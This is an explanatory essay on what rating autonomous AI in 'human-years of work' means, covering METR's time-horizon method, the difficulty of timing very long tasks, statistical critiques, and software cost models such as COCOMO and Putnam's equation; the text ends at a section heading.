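# What "Human-Years of Work" Means as a Measure of Autonomous AI Capability

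## What a human-year of work is, and how AI came to be rated in human time

A human-year is the amount of work that one person does in a year of full-time employment, about 2,000 hours. "Person-year" means the same thing, and a person-month is a twelfth of it. The unit comes from project planning. If a payroll system took thirty human-years, the people who worked on it spent about 60,000 hours in total. In the 2020s, researchers began to rate artificial intelligence (AI) systems by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the systems can complete. On this scale, a leading model from 2019 is at two seconds. The best public models of late 2026 are at around a working week, and people already argue about what a rating of months or years would mean.

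The total number of hours is enough for a project planner, who has to pay for them. Someone testing how much an AI system can do by itself also needs to know whether 2,000 hours of work came from one person working for a year or fifty people working for a week.

### Effort, solo time and team time

Suppose a company needs an invoicing system that one experienced programmer, working alone and full time, would finish in twelve months. To get it sooner, the company assigns four equally good programmers, and they finish in four months. How much work was that?

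The *effort*, the total working time of everyone on the job, was sixteen person-months, or one and a third human-years. The *solo time*, how long one qualified person would need alone, is still twelve months, even though nobody did it that way. The *calendar time*, from the start of the job to its end, was four months. If four was a sensible number of people, four months is also the *team time*, the calendar time a well-staffed team would need. So the same invoicing system counts as 1.33 years of work, one year, or a third of a year, depending on the measure.

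The four extra person-months went to coordination. The programmers had to agree on how their parts would fit, explain things to each other and repair mismatches, and a lone programmer does much less of this. Hiring more people could also shorten the job only so far, because some steps cannot start until others finish. For example, nobody can test the tax calculation until it is written. The longest chain of such steps, called the critical path, sets the shortest possible calendar time.

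The effort a job takes depends on how it is staffed. Solo time does not, but for large jobs it is usually hypothetical. Companies record hours and dates, which give effort and calendar time, but they do not have one person build an entire operating system to measure the solo time. This is a problem for rating AI, because the ratings are based on solo time, which is easy to measure for small tasks but can hardly be measured for large ones.

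There is more than one convention for converting working hours into months and years. The 2,000-hour year is fifty weeks of forty hours. METR, the nonprofit organisation behind most of the measurements of AI in human time, counts a month as 167 working hours, which is one-twelfth of that year. COCOMO, a model that software engineers have used since the 1980s to estimate project costs, uses a person-month of 152 hours, which leaves out holidays and vacation and adds up to 1,824 hours a year. This 9% difference rarely matters, but confusing working hours with clock hours does. A calendar month has about 730 hours, so a program that runs day and night for a month runs for more than four working months, and a "24-hour task" takes a person three working days.

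### Why anyone rates AI in human time

The usual way to test an AI model is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which the model gets a percentage score. A benchmark stops being useful once models can solve nearly all of its problems, sometimes only a year or two after they failed nearly all of them. Someone then has to write a harder set, and scores on the new set can't be compared with scores on the old one.

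Human time offers a common unit for rating AI systems. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed a version called "t-AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. People tend to argue about whether a given system is an AGI or not, but Ngo's definition makes it a matter of degree. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time *t* to do the task. A one-month AGI, for example, beats most experts who get a month per task.

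METR turned the idea into a measurement in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) credits Ngo but sets a much lower standard. Ngo's system has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas METR requires only a 50% success rate on tasks that skilled people have completed, drawn from a few technical fields. A one-week rating from METR therefore falls well short of a one-week AGI in Ngo's sense.

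David Rein, one of the co-authors, explained in an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, why tasks are rated by time rather than directly by difficulty. AI models could already solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can do, yet they failed at slightly complicated errands. A scale of expertise would place such models near the top despite this weakness. Timing people who already have the expertise removes it from the measure, leaving something closer to the number of actions a task requires. Rein called this intuition "mushy" and did not want to rely on it too heavily.

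The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation needs about as long to do it as someone multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand, though the equation is in some sense harder. Rein replied, more or less, that this is intended. A rating in human time therefore measures how long a task takes, not how much brilliance it requires, so a theorem that only five people alive could prove, each in an afternoon, would count as an afternoon's work.

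### The time horizon and its formula

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people anywhere from one second to thirty hours. They gave each task a length, in most cases by timing skilled people on it. Then they set AI agents to work on the same tasks. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line, that works in a loop so that it can carry out a task over many steps. For each agent they fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time:

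$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are numbers the researchers choose so that the curve best fits the agent's record. The logistic function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equals one half at zero. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% *time horizon*. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

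The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*) raised to the power *β*. Take an invented agent with a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 1, so that the odds are simply four hours divided by the human time:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
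| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 week (40 hours) | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 month (167 hours) | 1 to 42 | 2.3% |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 1 to 500 | 0.2% |

This agent's 80% time horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.8 and 1.

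The last three rows of the table are extrapolation, since the 2025 suite had no task longer than thirty hours. The formula also assumes that every tenfold increase in human time is an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Since the steps are unequal even within the range of the data, the formula is a weak guide to tasks far longer than those tested.

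At the task length where a model succeeds half the time overall, its success rate still varies widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at around a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Plenty of work needs a success rate far above 50%, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them flawed.

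Kwa and colleagues used this method to estimate a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months over that period. By extending the trend, they projected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Growth has been faster than that line. METR (2026) revised its task suite in January and measured a doubling time since 2024 of 89 days, compared with 109 on the old suite. That month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. However, the 95% confidence interval for that model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks that long. In May,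 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

### What the horizon does not measure

The time horizon measures how long the tasks an agent can complete would take a person, though people often take it for the length of time the agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, in part because they write code in one go and look fewer things up, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person eight hours in an hour or two. An agent that has been running for thirty hours, on the other hand, may have done only what a person could do in twenty minutes. In a note that METR published about nine months after the 2025 paper, one of the paper's main authors described the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, where "serial" means that the labor is that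 of one person working alone.

An AI with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job with an eight-hour day. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. Most jobs involve other people, vaguer goals, and results that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks than on others of equal length. The field of work matters even more. When METR applied the same method to visual computer use (operating software by looking at the screen), the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

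A task's rating also depends on who is timed. METR times people who have the right skills but have never seen the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters on a handful of fixes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. At those ratios, a task rated at two hours could take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

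That caveat is simple to apply to a two-hour task but harder to apply to a year-long one, because anyone who spends a year on a project becomes an insider long before the end. A year-long rating would mix the newcomer's slow first weeks with the insider's fast later months in an unknown proportion.

### One long task, or many short ones

Measuring a time horizon requires a definition of a single task. METR defines one as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. It therefore counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Finding a few facts in ten million words of text isn't a single long task either, since many people, or many copies of an AI, could each search a portion. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals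 new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

The rule rarely matters for tasks of a few hours. People don't usually split a three-hour debugging job among five people, because explaining it would take longer than doing it, so effort, solo time and team time are all three hours.

At 1,000 hours, half a human-year, an agent's predicted success depends almost entirely on the rule for what counts as a single task, even when the effort and solo time are the same. If the work consists of 1,000 separate one-hour problems, the invented agent with the four-hour horizon gets about 800 of them right at the first attempt, and the failures then have to be found and retried. If the work is a single task in METR's sense, the curve gives the agent a 0.4% chance of finishing it.

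| Job | Solo time | Team time | Length under METR's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate one-hour problems | 1,000 hours | 1 hour, with 1,000 people | 1 hour |
| One chain of debugging, each step dependent on the last | 1,000 hours | about 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| The invoicing system | 2,000 hours | about 670 hours | unclear |

METR's rule agrees with the team time in the two clear cases. A thousand people could do the problem set in an hour, but adding people would not speed up the debugging. So although METR gets its human times from people working alone, its rule allows only tasks that a team would not have done much faster.

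The invoicing system does not fit METR's rule, which sorts jobs only into those that split trivially and those that do not. Four programmers did split it, so it is hard to call it a single 2,000-hour task. But the split was not trivial. It added four person-months of work, and deciding where to divide the system and making the parts fit together belonged to none of the parts. One could defend a rating of 2,000 hours (the solo time), 670 hours (the team time), or the length of the longest piece that a single programmer had to handle, which might be two weeks. The highest of these ratings is 25 times the lowest, and METR's rule gives no way to choose among them.

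Most work of that size is divided among several people, as the invoicing system was. METR's note points out that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long tasks that people do require collaboration. Single long tasks may still exist. The company used four people because it was in a hurry, and dividing a job among a team does not show that the pieces were independent. But if most large projects can be split into pieces of a week or so, an AI that can do a week's work, with some way of organising the pieces, may be closer to doing years of work than its rating suggests. Otherwise, it first has to get much better at single long tasks.

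METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

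A human-year is fifty such weeks. METR's note leaves open what an AI with a three-year horizon could do, because none of METR's tasks involved any back-and-forth with a person. The AI might be able to take one person's place on a three-year project, with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do that person's whole job without help.

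## How the human time for a very long task is found, and whether it predicts difficulty

Rating an AI at three human-years requires tasks known to take a person three years. METR measures task lengths by paying people to do the tasks and timing them. This works for tasks of up to about a working day, but most of the lengths beyond that are guesses. Even if those guesses were perfect, nobody would know how much harder a year-long task is for AI than a week-long one.

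### How METR times a task

A timed attempt by a qualified person is called a human baseline. METR hires software engineers to make these attempts and typically collects about four per task. According to Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data, people and AI agents work under the same conditions, with written instructions, a field for the answer, and a program that scores it.

METR keeps only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* completion times). One very slow attempt raises this less than it would raise an ordinary average. Suppose four engineers try a task. Three finish in 3, 5 and 8 hours, and the fourth gives up after 10. The fourth engineer's time is left out, so the length of the task is the cube root of 3 × 5 × 8, or about 4.9 hours.

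Leaving out failures probably makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who fail tend to be those who would have needed the most time. If the fourth engineer had kept going and finished after 20 hours, the task's length would be 7 hours.

Skilled people also fail at some tasks, which raises the question of what an AI's 50% success rate should be compared with. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post that uses METR's baseline data, proposes measuring the longest task length at which an AI is still more reliable than the people METR timed. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. I would not put much weight on the faster figure, because a contractor who gives up on a dull task after a day may still have been able to do it.

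When too few people complete a task, or METR can't get a valid timing for some other reason, it uses an expert's estimate of how long the task would take a person. It did so for 29% of the tasks in its January 2026 suite.

### Where the timings run out

Those expert figures are concentrated among the long tasks. METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026, but the number it had timed on people went down:

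| | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed on people | 6 | 5 |

Of the 31 long tasks, 26 have guessed lengths, compared with about one in five of the 197 shorter tasks. Cotra gave the guessed lengths as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. In the same revision, METR also updated the human time for 26 of the original 170 tasks.

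The 2025 data had few tasks even at lengths of a few hours. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, counted only six samples between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could have raised its model's horizon by training it on such contests, without improving it at other work of the same length.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and that the suite needed much longer ones. The new measurements that Kinniment and colleagues published in November include longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. The lengths at the top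 of the scale therefore still depend on estimates.

Timing people on a two-year task is expensive. One attempt takes 4,000 hours, which costs $400,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, so the usual four attempts cost $1.6 million. METR now has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A suite with as many two-year tasks would need about $50 million and 248 human-years, not including replacements for people who quit or fail.

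METR has worked on a very different scale. Thomas Kwa, an author of the 2025 paper, wrote in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) that METR made as few tasks as it could while still getting acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to make. It had already spent over $150,000. At the assumed rate, that would pay one engineer for nine months.

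A large AI company could afford $50 million, but it would still have to wait two years for the first person to finish the task. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in that time, from one working week to roughly two working years, which is about the length of the task.

The measured time also depends on which tools people may use. An engineer who works without AI for two years gives a clean baseline, but hardly anyone still works that way. If the engineer uses AI, the result no longer measures human time, and the tools will change several times before the task is finished.

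### How good guesses about long projects are

Companies have long estimated how much work software projects will take, so there is a record of how accurate their estimates are. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) covers surveys that mostly asked companies to compare their estimates with what the projects eventually took. Between 60% and 80% of projects overran on effort or schedule, and the average overrun was 30–40%. This was much less than the 89% average cost overrun in a widely quoted report by the Standish Group, a consultancy.

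Formal models aren't clearly better than experienced people at estimating how long work will take. Jørgensen's 2004 review of expert estimation found fifteen studies that compared the two. Experts did better in five, models did better in five, and the other five found no difference. METR therefore has no good reason to expect better estimates of task length from a cost model than from its experts.

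An average overrun of 30–40% would hardly matter for rating AI. A task that an expert estimates will take one year would take about 1.35 years, so an AI that can do it should be rated slightly higher. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40% error equals less than two months of progress.

Some projects exceed their estimates by far more than the average. Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied 1,471 IT projects for a 2011 article in *Harvard Business Review*. The average cost overrun was only 27%, but one project in six went over budget by an average of 200%. If guesses about benchmark tasks were wrong in the same way, a suite of five tasks that each take a year would have a 60% chance of including at least one such extreme underestimate.

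Flyvbjerg and five co-authors later examined 5,392 IT projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) and found that cost overruns follow a power law. This means that overruns become rarer only slowly as they get bigger, so a few enormous ones can dominate the average, and a small sample is a poor guide to it. The researchers suggest that this happens because the components of IT systems depend on each other. In their simulation, a problem in one component set off problems in others, which was enough to produce very large overruns.

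If that explanation is right, time estimates for long benchmark tasks are likely to be poor. METR's rule for what counts as a single long task selects work whose parts depend on each other, and people are worst at estimating how long such work takes.

Estimates for benchmark tasks avoid two problems common in company projects, where customers change their minds about what they want and bidders guess low to win contracts. However, a company eventually finds out how much work its project took, and its estimators can learn from the result. When an expert estimates that a benchmark task would take one person two years, usually nobody ever does the task, so the estimate is never checked. Company records don't help much either, because for jobs of that size they show a team's effort rather than the time one person would need.

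### What wrong lengths do to a horizon

METR calculates time horizons as if each task's length were known exactly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation in late November without that assumption. The new estimates of the horizons and the doubling time include the uncertainty from failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and guessed task lengths.

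The doubling time barely changed. It moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable:

| Change to the human times | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each task's length | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% higher |
| Shift the times by as much as people typically differ from each other | 2.3 times higher or lower |

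The growth rate of the horizon is more robust than its level because METR's formula depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the length of the task. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the time between doublings stays the same. Even a factor of 2.3 in the horizon shifts the estimated date when AI will reach a given level by only about four months at the recent pace of progress.

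An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR's lengths are right for one-hour tasks but its "40-hour" tasks really take 80 hours, then going from the first to the second would be 6.3 doublings rather than 5.3, and the true doubling time would be about 16% shorter. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger engineers, because those tasks would then look too short. Only METR has the data to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

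Guessed lengths could cause the same problem, since they are common for long tasks and rare for short ones. The reanalysis offers limited reassurance because hardly any of the long tasks have a measured time to compare with the guess. I trust its result much more for horizons of a few hours than for horizons of months.

The statistical method also matters more for the newest models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Recent models solve nearly every task in the suite, so their estimated horizons depend on a few long tasks and the details of the method.

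### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Accurate human times would still be a poor measure of what an AI can do if long tasks weren't much harder for AI than short ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues for using length because agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills for any single step. If so, tasks with more steps should be harder. On METR's tasks, the time experts took did strongly predict whether models succeeded.

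Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this relationship in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They borrowed a method from educational testing called item-response theory, which estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the record of who answered what. Here the models are the students. In simplified form:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

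The first equation gives the chance *p* that model *j* solves task *i*, which rises with the model's ability *α* and falls with the task's difficulty *θ*. The second breaks down that difficulty: the function *f* converts the human time *T* into an average difficulty, *ξ* adjusts for the task's family of similar tasks, and *ε* adjusts for anything specific to the task itself. METR's method in effect assumes that *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian assumed only that *f* never decreases as *T* increases, and estimated its shape from the data.

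The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A model with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon, although METR's chart shows them almost two doublings apart.

To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their statistical models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every family. On average, their predictions beat the straight line's on all twelve measures they used. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

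The flat stretch may also explain why the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 in METR's January revision. When tasks of very different lengths are about equally hard, a small change in the set of tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon without much change in what the model can do.

Tasks of the same length still vary a lot in difficulty, as GPT-5's record near its horizon showed. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the chance of success depended only on a task's length and a model's ability, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

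Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. When a model's success rate is already high, an easy task can raise it only a little, but a hard one can lower it a lot. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on a typical task of some length therefore averages less than 80% across all tasks of that length. But Nguyen and Fithian also allowed for this variation, and their curves for the strongest models hardly differ from the simpler curves. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error, and I don't think the question is settled.

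METR's chart may not depend on human time very much. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores, which have no particular unit, to fit METR's horizons. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly (*R*² of 0.996), and more closely than the improved horizons from the same analysis did. The chart seems to be a good record of how fast AI is improving at METR's tasks, whether or not the hours on its axis can be taken literally.

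However, a claim about human-years requires those hours far beyond the range of the data, which ends at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason for the curve to stay straight after that. If it went flat between a week and a year, an AI that had mastered week-long tasks would soon manage year-long ones. If it became steeper, progress measured in human time could slow sharply even while ability kept rising at the same rate.

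### Whether human time works outside METR's suite

Most long projects include a lot of non-programming work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a good test of how well human time predicts difficulty in such work, because it consists of fairly long office and professional tasks on a computer. For example, an agent might have to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, checking it against emails and bank records, and responding to a new message that arrives halfway through.

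The benchmark has 108 tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours of active work for a skilled person. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, so one would expect a success rate of more than 80% on tasks of about 1.6 hours. Newer models have made the score out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it still shows how much performance differed between the two kinds of work for models of about the same generation.

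Longer tasks were harder here too. The original OSWorld tasks had a median of about two minutes, and Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a cleaned-up version of them. With the two scores and the two medians, METR's formula gives a fall in success about as steep as Kwa and colleagues found for software, and a horizon of about 17 minutes. That is about 40 times shorter than 12 hours, at the low end of the 40- to 100-fold gap that METR found between software and visual computer use.

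This calculation is rough, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can always be made to fit two points, and the new tasks differ from the old ones in more than length. Still, it suggests that human time can predict how quickly success declines as tasks of one kind get longer, but not the length at which the decline begins for another kind.

The XLANG team also found that agents completed almost none of the longest workflows, though they earned a good deal of partial credit, and that tasks people find easy were often hard for agents. The agents operated the software competently, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They struggled most when they had to work out something nobody had told them, which need not take a person long.

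Even within a single field, human time can be a poor predictor of AI success. METR's own comparison of domains found only a low correlation between the two on questions about videos. A 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, found the same weakness across a broad range of tasks from the labour market. A critic in Transformer, a publication about AI, also pointed out that annotators guessed the human times for many of the benchmarks in METR's comparison.

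Work inside AI companies also seems to differ from METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal tasks. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are less reliable than they look, because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than from METR's tests. But the gap is about as large as the one for computer use, and it concerns technical work, which METR's tasks should represent best.

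METR's November update moved towards this kind of work. Some of its new tasks call for judgment and have no answer a program can check. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The update therefore made the suite's tasks both longer and more open-ended, and the effects of these two changes are easy to confuse. If an AI fails at a month-long research task, the cause could be the task's length or a single judgment that would take a good researcher an afternoon. METR could separate the two effects by comparing results on short tasks that need judgment with results on long tasks that a program can score.

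## How effort and calendar time grow with the size of a project

Company records show the hours that teams spent on thousands of software projects, many of which took several human-years, but not how long one person would have taken alone. Researchers have used these records to build cost models, which are formulas that predict a project's effort and calendar time from the size of the planned product and some facts about the work and the people. Effort and calendar time can differ greatly for the same product.

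### COCOMO and a 100,000-line product

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published the best-known cost model in 1981. Research on such models had begun in earnest, as Boehm wrote in *Software development cost estimation approaches*, with a 1965 study of 104 attributes of 169 projects. Boehm's own model, COCOMO (short for Constructive Cost Model), rested on 63 projects. Its simplest version has two equations:

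$$P = a\,S^{b}, \qquad T = 2.5\,P^{d}$$

*S* is the size of the product in thousands of lines of code, *P* is the effort in person-months, and *T* is the calendar time in months. The other three numbers depend on the type of project. "Organic" projects involve familiar work in a stable setting without tight deadlines. "Embedded" projects have tight constraints and often have to work with complex hardware, as flight-control software does. "Semi-detached" projects fall in between.

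| Project type | *a* | *b* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 2.4 | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| Semi-detached | 3.0 | 1.12 | 0.35 |
| Embedded | 3.6 | 1.20 | 0.32 |

The exponent *b* is above 1 for all three types, so effort grows faster than the size of the product, a diseconomy of scale. Doubling the number of lines of code multiplies the effort by 2.07 in an organic project and by 2.30 in an embedded one.

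A product of 100,000 lines has an *S* of 100. For an organic project, 100 to the power 1.05 is 125.9, and multiplying by 2.4 gives 302 person-months of effort. Raising 302 to the power 0.38 gives 8.76, and multiplying by 2.5 gives 21.9 months of calendar time. For an embedded project, 100 to the power 1.20 is 251.2, which leads to 904 person-months of effort and 22.1 months of calendar time.

| Project type | Effort | Calendar time | Average team |
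|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 302 person-months (25 human-years) | 22 months | 14 people |
| Semi-detached | 521 person-months (43 human-years) | 22 months | 23 people |
| Embedded | 904 person-months (75 human-years) | 22 months | 41 people |

The embedded product takes three times as much effort as the organic one, although both are the same size and take a well-staffed team 22 months. An AI would do 25 human-years of work by building the organic product and 75 by building the embedded one, but its rating in team time would be 22 months either way.

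Part of the threefold gap comes from using the simplest version of the model. The intermediate version adds adjustments for factors such as required reliability and memory limits. It keeps the same exponents but changes *a* to 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8, according to a table in a University of Freiburg exercise. Before any adjustments, the two products then take 403 and 703 person-months, a ratio of 1.75. Embedded projects usually need larger upward adjustments, which widens the gap again. The same table puts organic projects below 50,000 lines, and the organic product of 100,000 lines is twice that limit.

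COCOMO also ignores factors such as changing requirements, staff turnover and the customer's skill, according to the University of Waterloo lecture slides *Constructive Cost Model*. The slides also point out that users have to predict the size of the product before anyone has written it. The size of finished software can be measured, so people can also use COCOMO to put a price on code that an AI has already written.

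### What sets the exponent in COCOMO II

Boehm and several colleagues later replaced the three project types with a sliding scale. USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives the new equations, which the researchers calibrated on 161 projects:

$$P = 2.94\,S^{E}\prod_i M_i, \qquad E = 0.91 + 0.01\sum_{j=1}^{5} F_j, \qquad T = 3.67\,P^{\,0.28+0.2(E-0.91)}$$

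The multipliers *M* adjust for things like the programmers' ability and the quality of their tools, and all equal 1 for an average project. The five scale factors *F* determine the exponent. They measure how familiar the company is with this kind of product, how much freedom it has in meeting the requirements, how thoroughly it settles the design and deals with the main risks early on, how well everyone involved, including the customers, works together, and how mature its development process is. Each factor is 0 at its best rating and between 5 and 8 at its worst.

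A 100,000-line product takes 194 person-months with the best ratings throughout, which make the exponent *E* 0.91, and 832 person-months with the worst, which make it 1.226. The manual's example of a typical large project, with an exponent of 1.15, takes 587 person-months (49 human-years) over 30 months, with about 20 people.

Managers can influence three of the five factors, which are early design, teamwork and process. A human-year rating therefore depends partly on how well the human company in the comparison runs its projects. Under this model, the same AI-built product could correctly be rated at 69 human-years when compared with a badly organised company and 16 when compared with a well-organised one.

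COCOMO II's equations give a calendar time of 16 months for the best-rated project and 37 months for the worst, so they do not reproduce the result that calendar time stays the same. Effort still differs much more, by a factor of 4.3, compared with 2.3 for calendar time.

In both versions, calendar time grows roughly with the cube root of effort. A project with ten times the effort takes only about twice as long, because about five times as many people work on it. If an AI progressed from projects of one human-year to projects of ten, the gain would therefore be tenfold measured in effort, but only about twofold measured in the calendar time a human team would need.

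### Putnam's equation and the price of a deadline

The 22 and 30 months above are the schedules COCOMO predicts when nobody is in a particular hurry. Lawrence Putnam, who founded the estimation company QSM, built a model in which the schedule is a choice with a price:

$$S = C\,K^{1/3}\,t^{4/3} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad K = \frac{(S/C)^3}{t^{4}}$$

For a given product and state of technology and methods (*C*), total effort (*K*) is inversely proportional to the fourth power of development time (*t*). Finishing in 10% less time therefore takes about 52% more human-years, since 1/0.9⁴ ≈ 1.52.

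Under the equation, effort also grows with the cube of size if the deadline stays fixed, so building a product twice as large in the same time takes eight times the effort. If the schedule instead grows with the cube root of effort, as it roughly does in COCOMO, effort grows with size to the power of 9/7, or about 1.29, which is slightly above the top of COCOMO II's range.

Putnam's *K* includes the effort of fixing and maintaining a product as well as developing it. It comes from Peter Norden's staffing curve, described in The Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering data. Staffing rises to a peak and then tails off, and Putnam took the peak as the end of development. By then, according to Norden's formula, a team has spent 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 39%, of the total effort. A system might therefore count as 39 human-years of work if the count stops at delivery, or 100 if it includes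 later fixes and maintenance.

COCOMO II has a much milder penalty for haste. It multiplies effort by 1.14 if a company cuts the schedule to 85% of normal and by 1.43 at 75%, and it gives no saving for taking longer. The table applies both rules to the manual's 100,000-line example, starting from the same 49 human-years:

| Schedule | Calendar time | Effort under COCOMO II | Effort under the fourth power |
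|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of normal | 22 months | 70 human-years | 155 human-years |
| 85% | 25 months | 56 human-years | 94 human-years |
| Normal | 30 months | 49 human-years | 49 human-years |
| 130% | 39 months | 49 human-years | 17 human-years |
| 160% | 48 months | 49 human-years | 7 human-years |

The number of human-years this product takes depends on its schedule, even under the milder rule. Under Putnam's rule, that number varies more than twentyfold across schedules of roughly two to four years.

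The two models, both respected, differ even more on how long one person would take to build this ordinary product, with estimates elevenfold apart. If the schedule is lengthened until the work needs only one person, the fourth power implies that this person would finish in about four and a half years. COCOMO II does not reduce the effort when the schedule is longer, so it implies 49 years. Both estimates lie far outside the range the models were meant for.

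### Doubts about the fourth power

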